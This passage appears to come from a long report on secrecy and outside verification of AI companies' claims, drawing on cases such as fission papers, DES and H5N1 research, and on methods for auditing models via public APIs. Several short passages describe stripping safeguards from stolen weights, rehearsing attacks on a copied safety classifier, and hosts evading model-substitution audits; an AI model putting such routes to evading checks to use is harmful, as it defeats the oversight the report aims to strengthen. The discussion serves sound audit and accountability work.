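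Joliot refused to join the secrecy pact. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, attributes this to one letter that had appeared in a journal. Weart found more reasons in the papers and memories of the people involved. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible promoters were two refugees. His group needed the credit to raise money for work on nuclear power. He also thought copies of withheld papers would reach Germany anyway, and a news release had wrongly reported that Americans had made his discovery first.

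In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

### What silence hid and what it gave away

American physicists tried again in 1940, after a government committee had told them to arrange any censorship themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before publication. He and a few colleagues reviewed the papers by post, released the harmless ones and held back the others, which he expected to publish eventually with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. France was collapsing, and several physicists who would have opposed the plan six months earlier now supported it.

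One of the most valuable secrets was a measurement that Columbia had already decided to keep quiet. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but gave way when a senior colleague asked too. German physicists later measured the same quantity, probably with impure carbon, got too high a figure and turned to a much rarer material. Two of Joliot's colleagues who had escaped to Britain made a similar mistake, but they could eventually compare their result with Fermi's. Without publication, the Germans had no such figure to check theirs against, so they missed the chance to find their mistake. Weart claims only that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

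The arrangement depended on authors noticing that their work was dangerous. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new material for bombs. In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of the first step towards that material, because they hadn't connected their work with fission.

Missing papers can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through some foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he concluded the West was building a bomb and wrote to tell Stalin. Two years earlier the *Physical Review* had printed his and Konstantin Petrzhak's discovery that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. According to a Soviet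 account that the bookseller Ptak passes on, the lack of any American response to that paper helped convince the Soviets.

The story is easy to exaggerate. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet intelligence had reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to the summary published with a letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, intelligence reports and Soviet scientists both prodded Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

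After the war Congress made the physicists' voluntary secrecy a legal requirement. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the Act applied to it from the moment anyone produced it, inside or outside the government. The Act also cut Britain off from the information, though British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Britain repeated much of the work and tested its own bomb in 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project.

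Physicists inside the project could still check one another's results, and the project's most important claims could be tested decisively, since a reactor either runs or doesn't. Claims that something is safe can seldom be tested that decisively.

### A cipher with unexplained tables

In 1977 the American government published the full procedure for its standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), so banks could use it and mathematicians could try to break it. DES scrambles a message in blocks, in sixteen rounds, using a key and eight tables of numbers. IBM's designers did not say how they had chosen the tables, because the reasons would have revealed a code-breaking technique that they were keeping secret for the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, publishing the technique would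 have weakened America's lead over other countries in cryptography.

Many people suspected that the tables contained a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated in secret. Its published summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, reported that the agency had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough. Readers could not see the evidence, and the suspicion continued.

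Suspicion of the tables in the Data Encryption Standard lost most of its force only after academics, including Biham and Shamir, had rediscovered differential cryptanalysis. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* records that Coppersmith, one of the standard's designers, told them his team had kept the technique secret for 18 years. In 1994 he listed the eight rules that the tables had to satisfy and three more for the step that follows them. Readers could check these rules against the published tables without trusting him, and outsiders had already worked out several of them. But this check could not rule out that the designers had some further aim that he left out.

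Critics had found the cipher's real weakness without any help, because it was in the published part. The key was 56 bits long, which allows

2⁵⁶ ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶

different keys. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so with a 128-bit key the search would have taken 2⁷², or nearly five thousand billion billion, times as long.

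The secrecy about DES therefore protected a code-breaking method for most of two decades, but it also led to a long distrust of tables that were in fact unusually good. That distrust was reasonable, because to outsiders the silence about DES looked much like the silence about a later American standard that may have contained a back door. The later standard, issued in 2006, included a method of generating random numbers that relied on unexplained constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a back door. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and the standards agency told users to abandon the method.

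### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist teaching in Paris, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Everything except the key can then be public. Coppersmith's analysis of DES follows this principle by assuming an attacker who knows the complete specification and lacks only the key.

The government applied the principle more fully when it replaced DES. In 1997 its standards agency invited proposals from anywhere in the world and asked entrants to explain their design choices. Fifteen designs entered the contest, and for two years cryptographers attacked one another's entries in public. They broke one at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 the agency chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. In 2003 the NSA approved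 it for protecting classified documents.

Openness suits ciphers because the part that must stay secret is small, random and replaceable. A bank that loses a key can issue another. Publishing a cipher also helps defenders more than attackers, because friendly experts can find flaws before anyone depends on it.

Dangerous knowledge has no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can be replaced after a leak. If a paper explains how to make a virus more contagious, the explanation itself needs protecting. A critic who finds a mistake in the method may also be improving it. Software flaws fall between these two cases because the maker can repair them, so researchers commonly tell the maker first and publish once a repair is ready.

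Kerckhoffs's principle fits AI safeguards better than dangerous AI abilities. A classifier that stops harmful requests only while attackers don't know how it works is a poor one, so a company should be able to describe its design and the rules it enforces. However, someone with a copy of the classifier could practice attacks in private until one succeeded. The company could therefore reasonably treat the classifier's weights as the key, although retraining a classifier takes longer than changing a password.

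### Forty-six papers

Academic cryptographers and the NSA also argued about who could stop a paper. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how an NSA employee wrote from his home address in 1977 to warn an engineering society that presenting certain papers at its symposium might break the arms export law. The society went ahead, but some professors presented their students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing. The following year, the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, not to disclose a device he had invented, and threatened him with two years in prison if he did. The office gave no reason and withdrew the order after protests.

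A committee of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer then worked out a voluntary system. From 1981, authors could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the agency's director and three by the president's science adviser. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction.

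Neither side was fully satisfied. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would one day slip through. Davida, who sat on the committee, wrote the only dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and he thought a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

Wallerstein cautioned that cryptography was unusual. The field had a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency used cryptography itself. AI research is far larger, and many of the experts on the most capable models work for the companies whose claims are in question.

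In the same year a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered whether the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from open American research. The panel's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union was gaining a good deal from American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", meaning staying ahead, to security by secrecy. It advised against restricting any university research unless the technology met four conditions. The technology had to be moving quickly from science to application, have identifiable military uses (or be a production technique with both civilian and military uses), offer the Soviet Union a significant benefit in the near term, and be unavailable from any other source except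 allies who guarded it equally well. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed.

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government must classify any work that national security requires it to control. Academics were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole.

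The directive covers federally funded research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and it expressly excludes proprietary research. It stops the government from quietly suppressing a university's study of an AI model, but it gives the university no right to information held by the model's maker.

### Ferrets

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which resemble humans in some of the ways they catch flu. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Until these experiments, scientists weren't sure it could adapt to spread among mammals.

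In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board's members called this an unprecedented step in the life sciences. According to official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board also wanted the papers to include more about how the scientists had protected laboratory workers and the public.

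*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, by Butler and Ledford, reports that the board feared accidents as well as terrorism, since full details might tempt more laboratories to work on the virus. The board's request wasn't binding, but *Science* and *Nature* both held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In January the researchers also suspended their work on such viruses for 60 days.

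In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including some directly involved in the research, and let them read the full and censored versions under tight security. They decided that redaction would not work, because the methods were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could fill in the gaps. Laboratories watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses also needed the details, but there was no system for deciding who qualified, who would judge that, or how so many laboratories in different countries would keep them secret.

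The American board met again at the end of March, with revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after changes. The majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought they did. Both groups had read the same manuscript and questioned the author in person. They also disagreed about the benefits, since the minority doubted existing surveillance could make much use of the data soon.

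The government accepted the new advice in April (HealthDay, 2012), and both papers had appeared by the end of June. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), the board still wanted Fouchier's paper to leave out some information he had given the board in private.

The dispute delayed publication by about six months, and the pause in research lasted about a year. It is hard to say what harm, if any, this prevented. No one is known to have misused the papers, but the absence of a rare disaster is weak evidence that the risk was small. During the delay, the public could not judge how dangerous the viruses were. Kawaoka wrote in January that his virus had not killed any ferrets, but most readers could not check this because his paper was under embargo.

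### Weights and vetted customers

The WHO group saw no purpose in destroying the viruses and left them in the secure laboratories where they already were. The weights of an AI model resemble the virus samples more than the papers, because someone who has them doesn't need instructions for making them. This is the best argument for keeping weights closed. A thief can strip out the safeguards and run the model on his own computers, out of reach of the company's classifiers and logs. The argument doesn't extend to the results of safety tests, which a company can publish without releasing the weights.

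The Corson panel's four conditions help show when the security argument for secrecy holds. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could plausibly meet the first three. The fourth fails as soon as someone else releases weights that are about as capable, and from then on secrecy protects little while still preventing outsiders from checking the model. A company that relies on this argument should therefore review it regularly. The argument also assumes that the company can keep thieves out, which outsiders have difficulty checking.

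In 2026 AI companies also restricted some models or functions because these could help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos to approved applicants solves a problem that the WHO group couldn't. Scientists keep what they learn from a paper, but Anthropic runs Mythos itself, so it can monitor how customers use it and close an account. Customers would still know about any software flaws they had already found.

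The group's other questions, about who qualifies and who decides, remain, and Anthropic answers them itself. Its decisions also determine who can check its claims. Mozilla could test how well Mythos finds flaws because it had access. An applicant whom Anthropic turns away can neither use the tool nor find out whether it is as good, or as dangerous, as the company says. Ordinary customers are affected too, since Fable's safeguards sometimes interfere with harmless work.

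Restrictions justified by security also keep rivals from copying a product, and outsiders can't see which motive is stronger. They can guess wrong, as British physicists did when they thought Szilard was after money. Outsiders can more usefully apply Resnik's test and ask whether the security reason fits what a company withholds, as it does for the weights of a model that can break into computer systems.

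### Hiding the method and hiding the evidence

Secrecy about how to do harm can spread to evidence about whether something is safe. In 1953, after the American government tested atomic bombs in Nevada, several thousand sheep died on nearby ranches. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, denied that fallout was to blame, and the ranchers lost their case against the government in 1956. Records that became public in the late 1970s showed that some of the government's experts had suspected radiation. Measurements of radiation in the dead sheep would not have helped anyone build a bomb. In 1982 the judge from the 1956 case ruled that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court later overturned that ruling.

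Much of the evidence for AI safety claims can be separated from dangerous information just as easily. An attacker learns almost nothing from the number of blocked requests, which version of the model an external evaluator tested, or how many tests a company ran but left out of its system card.

Separating the two is harder when the claim is that safeguards withstand attack, because the evidence includes attacks that worked. A company can publish how many people tried, for how long, what kinds of attack they used and what share succeeded, while withholding the wording of the attacks. Once it has blocked an attack, it can often publish the wording too, as researchers publish details of software flaws after they are fixed. But some attacks on language models have no complete fix, and a method that works on one company's model may work on a rival's.

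Outside checking is hardest when a company claims that its model would give little help to someone making a biological weapon. The evidence consists of the testers' questions, the model's answers and an expert's judgement of what the answers lack. Publishing even a failed answer with the expert's comments can be risky, because the comments show what is missing. But outsiders who see only the verdict can't tell whether the questions were hard enough. A company could describe in general terms what would have counted as crossing its threshold, as thezvi asked of Anthropic, and say who marked the answers. It could do this without publishing the questions or answers.

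If a company reports a biological test with every model and then drops it, attackers can draw the same kind of conclusion from the omission that Flyorov drew from the journals. Using the same headings each time and marking every redaction would give away less and show readers how much is being withheld.

Experts with full access may still disagree, as the H5N1 board did. It published its vote and the minority's reasons along with its advice, so readers who never saw the manuscripts knew that a third of the voting members thought one of them was too dangerous to print. An AI company that shows dangerous evidence to several reviewers in confidence could also publish their advice, their vote and the reasons of any who disagreed.

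## What can an outsider learn about a model through its public service?

Few outsiders will see a company's confidential evidence. Most can only open an account on its public service, send text and read the replies. This access lets them run a benchmark, look for behaviour the company says it has prevented, or use the model as a tool for research on something else, but it does not support every conclusion that people draw from it.

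*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with studying a model through its public service. The company can change or withdraw the model (the "versioning problem"). Outsiders can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from the software around it (the "credit assignment problem"). The service returns text and little else (the "information restriction problem"). A researcher who runs her own copy of an open-weight model mostly avoids all three.

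### When the model changes or disappears

In August 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a model that turned written instructions into computer code. According to Blankvoort's *The benefits of open-source AI* (2026), nearly a hundred papers had used Codex by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model. OpenAI gave three days' notice. After researchers complained, it let them apply for continued access, but that access was temporary. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat a study of how well models summarise code, and found that most of it had run on a Codex model they could no longer use.

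A model can also change while keeping its name. Michaelov and colleagues counted three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a customer who asked for GPT-4o without specifying a date got whichever version was the default that day. The best-known evidence that versions differ came from Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

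But all 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested numbers that weren't, and concluded that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and 50% on a list that is half primes, even if it can't tell primes from other numbers. Chen and his colleagues then repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, and reported that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. By that measure the model had got worse, but by much less than they first reported. OpenAI had also labelled the two versions with different dates, so the test was not evidence of a secret change.

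Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for secret changes to models. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before picking one, and some services return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens along with the answer. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months in 2025 and recorded these probabilities. Because the probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged a change only when the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level. In their laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of extra training. A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

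They flagged 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that hosting companies ran for customers. The other three were at Microsoft's Azure and xAI, and none was among the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. Two of the hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions but declined to give details.

A researcher who rents an open-weight model from a host may have less assurance that it stays the same than one who uses a dated version of a closed model. OpenAI promises that its dated versions will not change in ways that affect their answers. Chauvin and colleagues flagged no changes in them, which is some evidence, though not conclusive, that OpenAI kept this promise. They had no independent record of when changes happened, and they watched only the first token of one reply, so they would have missed a new filter that acts on long conversations. They also couldn't tell whether a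 change came from a new model or new hardware. Their method works only where a service returns token probabilities, and 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, did so.

Researchers also stop using models by choice, and sooner than they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, traced 62 models through the papers that cited them. Models released in 2019 peaked in research use after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. A peak can be identified only once it has passed, so the later figure leaves out recent models that catch on slowly, but Trišović reports that the trend holds when she requires models to have reached a minimum age. The year of release predicted a model's useful life better than whether its weights were open. Open weights still matter because they let someone who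 doubts a result go back and run a model that others have abandoned.

### Which part of the service produced the answer?

Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds before a user's request. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a faulty update for the third. Anyone who tested Grok on X during those episodes would have measured the combined effect of its weights and the new instructions, with no way to separate them.

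System prompts are one part of the credit assignment problem. A service may also filter requests and answers, search the web, remember earlier conversations or pass a sum to a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model did better at arithmetic with a calculator than without one. If one company's service does sums better than another's, an outsider can't tell from that result alone whether the company trained a better model or connected a calculator. Even the rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities can change the text a good deal, and companies seldom disclose it.

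Having access only to the public service limits what outsiders can say about a company's explanations. If a company claims that a new training method made its model more honest, outsiders can send the same questions to the old and new services and might find that the new one gives fewer false answers. This would confirm that the product improved, but not that the training was responsible, because the company might have got the same result with a better system prompt.

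### Does the service run the model it names?

A hosting company can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin devised a check for this called Model Equality Testing. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model that she runs herself. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble her copy's answers as closely as her copy's answers resemble one another. In the summer of 2024 Gao and her colleagues tested 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's original weights.

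Such a difference doesn't show that anyone cheated. Hosts often round the weights to fewer digits so the model runs faster, and *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers also change the output through undisclosed settings and default system prompts. It proposes looking at the pattern of the difference. An unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, whereas a provider that sends a small share of requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers that stand out from the rest. In tests on real services and on mixtures the researchers made themselves, this method caught low rates of substitution with few requests.

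According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), earlier researchers showed that providers can escape detection by substituting models at random or by evading benchmark tests. Some identification methods also fail. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports an attempt to identify the model behind a service from the number of tokens it counted in 30 standard texts. The researchers fixed their pass mark before testing the services they had set aside. Their main hypothesis failed, and they cancelled the rest of the study and published the data.

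Model Equality Testing requires a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which outsiders have only when the weights are open. With a closed model, an outsider can still check whether a cloud firm's version matches the maker's own, or whether today's service matches last month's. But checking whether the service runs the checkpoint that the company tested for its system card requires access beyond the public service, because the company holds the only reference copy.

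### What the text leaves out

Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the third problem with a story about Marissa, who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be odd but workable, and water would be impossible. To find out whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves" and "water" as the next word. If a service returns only text, she sees the generated word, which may well be "clothes", but not the probabilities of the other two. Even a service that returns the 20 most likely tokens will probably omit "water".

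She could ask the model outright which filling makes more sense, but that would be a different test, of how well the model answers questions. Larger models with more training after the initial stage tend to do better at that. Closed models are often of this kind, so switching tests could make them look better than they are.

The missing probabilities also matter in practice. A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis would want to know how sure it is, and most methods of estimating this start from the probabilities of the answer. She can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that figure may not match the probabilities that produced it.

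### What a closed model is good enough for

Whether these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to establish. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is enough for an existence proof, which shows that some system did a certain thing at least once. It is also enough for producing answers that people can check for themselves, such as mathematical proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote them.

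They think researchers could in principle use a closed model to measure how a model behaves in general, but only if the company solved the versioning problem. Comparing two models also requires solving credit assignment, and explaining a model's behaviour from its outputs alone requires solving all three problems. Researchers can't use a closed model to study the internal mechanisms behind the behaviour. Open weights are enough for the first three tasks and sometimes for studying mechanisms, though that can also require the training data or code.

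Their verdict on measurement is somewhat harsh. They want companies to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give trustworthy assurances, and they know of no company that does all this. But Chauvin and colleagues' results suggest a dated version can remain stable for months. A benchmark score on such a version is a reasonable measurement while the version remains on sale, if the researcher says she measured the product, not the weights.

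For many safety claims, the service is the right thing to measure, because people use the model with its filters and instructions in place. A regulator who wants to know whether the service gives dangerous advice has little reason to care which component failed. Michaelov and colleagues accept this for research on how AI affects users and for studies of harm. If outsiders find the service giving advice that the company said it would refuse, the company can't defend itself by blaming a filter. Transcripts are easy to fake, though, so such a finding is most convincing while other people can still send the same request.

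A study of an open-weight model can still be flawed. The model may score well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private. Results can also vary with the hardware, and researchers can still choose a bad test. Running a large model also takes money and skill, although the American National Deep Inference Fabric and a European counterpart give researchers free access to the internal workings of some widely used open models.

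Michaelov and colleagues are more critical of the argument that researchers need closed models because they are the best. Showing that a closed model outperforms the others requires comparative evidence, which closed models make hard to get. This is a good reply to someone who picks a model based on a company's launch announcement, but a weaker one to a researcher who wants to know what the most capable systems can do at all, since she needs only one demonstration that a system can do something.

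### What happened when researchers tried again

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, all reporting experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five could be run. The team repeated each of these experiments up to 30 times, spending at most $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own results. The table gives one figure from each study.

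| Task | Published figure | Range in repeated runs | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python code into other languages (% successful) | 79.9 | 45.6–55.3 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising Python code (score) | 16.4 | 14.5–15.5 | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions (% equivalent to the correct pattern) | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws (precision, %) | 75.2 | 53.1–81.5 | Partly reproduced |
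| Sorting computer logs (similarity to the correct result on one dataset; 1 is a perfect match) | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

None of the five studies held up completely. The figure for security flaws fell inside the range partly because precision, the share of the model's warnings that were correct, varied so widely, from 50% to 82% between runs of the same experiment. A researcher who ran it once could have published either number in good faith.

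Most of the obstacles were ordinary and could have arisen with any model. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data and another 15 had packages too incomplete to use. Eight identified their model only with phrases such as "ChatGPT". The only obstacle specific to commercial models was their withdrawal, which stopped the team in at least four cases. In the code translation study, the original researchers had not recorded which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They also had to rebuild the software for running the translated programs. Either change could explain much of the gap. The sample is also small, and there is no matching set of studies with open-weight models for comparison.

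Other fields also have trouble reproducing results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites recent findings from the social and behavioural sciences that about half of published claims replicate with new data and only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original result.

Conference badges for research packages are weak evidence of quality. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the packages badged as reusable did not meet the badge's requirements a year later. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, reviewed 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that a badge often means only that a package exists, though they saw modest improvements in recent years.

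### Who uses closed models, and who pays

The 69 papers out of 85 suggest that most software engineering researchers use closed models, but across science as a whole, researchers who do so are a minority. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 AI models. Among papers that used or adapted a model, the share using one with open weights fell from 95.8% in 2018–2022 to 91.8% in 2023–2025. The 590 models include image and biology models, such as AlphaFold 2, and older language models that anyone can download, so these figures understate how much researchers rely on closed models when they need a chatbot.

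Dependence on models available only through a company's service is growing fastest in poorer countries. Among papers whose authors all worked in those countries, excluding China, the share that used such models rose from 0.4% to 10.0%. In China, where governments fund a larger proportion of the research than anywhere else in the study, the share was 3.0%.

Papers that acknowledged only public funding were 5 percentage points more likely to involve an open-weight model than papers with no identified funding. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits, which companies give researchers to spend on computing or AI services, were 3.8 points less likely to involve one, other things being equal. Grants of hardware or supercomputer time were associated with slightly more use of open models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because a donated chip runs whatever model the researcher chooses,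 while credits often work only on one company's platform.

The result for credits is shaky. It rests on 940 papers and shrinks to 1.9 points after adjustment for model size. Among papers with complete information on the authors' countries, it shrinks to 1.1 points, which chance could explain. Some of it is also true by definition, because a researcher with OpenAI credits will tend to use OpenAI's closed models. The researchers claim only an association, and they disclose that Microsoft helped fund the study and that they received OpenAI credits themselves. The link with public funding held up better, though it also shrank in the same checks. It may still reflect the kind of project that wins a public grant rather than the effect of the money.

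### What researchers and companies can do

Researchers can easily fix the most common faults. They can request a dated model version instead of a general model name, and record the version, the dates of the experiment, the settings and the exact prompts. They can also run an experiment many times and publish the spread of results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises keeping model versions fixed during a study, since an update halfway through could be mistaken for an effect of the experiment. It also notes that reproducing work on closed models depends on logs, prompts and descriptive records.

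If a researcher publishes a complete log of the answers she received, others can rescore them after the company has withdrawn the model. They can't collect new answers, but they can check whether she marked the old ones fairly. Popper's inquirer could do much the same with documents about the dead white ravens.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserved weights make later checks possible, but outsiders can do those checks only if the company lets them run the old models. A company could offer this for a limited time, or only to people who want to repeat a published study, and charge for the computing. Keeping chips ready for a model that few customers want is expensive. That is a real objection to keeping every version on general sale, but a much weaker objection to running old versions occasionally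 on request.

Finally, researchers can run an open-weight model alongside the closed one as a control. Angermeir and colleagues recommend considering this, though they did not test whether it makes results easier to reproduce. Half of the papers they examined didn't do it. Suppose someone repeats a study two years later and gets the old score on her own copy of the open model, but a different score on the closed one. Her questions and marking are probably sound, so she has good reason to suspect that the service has changed.

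## What access does each kind of claim about a model need?

Before an outsider can check a claim, she has to know what it means and how the company arrived at it. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21%, about 13, were directly verifiable on a six-part rubric for reproducibility. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the company had left out part of the test procedure, or readers had no access to the setting in which the company ran the test. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned" model is ambiguous. Anthropic's figure of 55% fewer blocked requests is clear enough, but outsiders can't check it because only Anthropic has the logs.

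Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. One person devised the rubric, and a second scorer might have sorted some claims differently. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the margin of error would run from about 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share faults, which would widen it. Claims that failed aren't necessarily false, and an outsider could still check some of them by testing the model.

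Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* reports a somewhat better result for 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Mahule judged 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call this pattern an "evidential inversion", where the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Their ranking of claims is a judgement made in a position paper, but Mahule's figures are consistent with it.

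With very little effort, the company could make some of these claims checkable by wording them more clearly. Others would still be uncheckable because the evidence is in the company's own records.

### A benchmark score

Suppose a company reports that its model solved 80% of the 500 problems in a public benchmark. If the company has published the whole test protocol and still sells the exact version it tested, anyone with an account can run the test again. She is unlikely to get exactly 80%, because the model's answers vary. The standard deviation of a single run is at most

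√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points, and that of the difference between two runs is at most about 2.5 points. A score of 77% would therefore be consistent with the claim, but a score of 70% would need explaining.

Reproducing a test score doesn't establish what the score shows. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A company that reports a score of 80% usually wants readers to conclude that the model can solve most problems of that kind. But if the problems were in its training data, the model may have memorised the answers, and an outsider who reran the test would get the same result. To rule this out, an evaluator has to search the training data or use new problems. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which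 scores developers on what they disclose, found that no major developer adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests. Using new problems doesn't require the company's data, but the company can always attribute a lower score to the new problems being harder.

### Fewer than one harmful answer in a thousand

Now suppose the company says that its model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. An outsider sends 3,000 independently chosen requests and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with what she saw:

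(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

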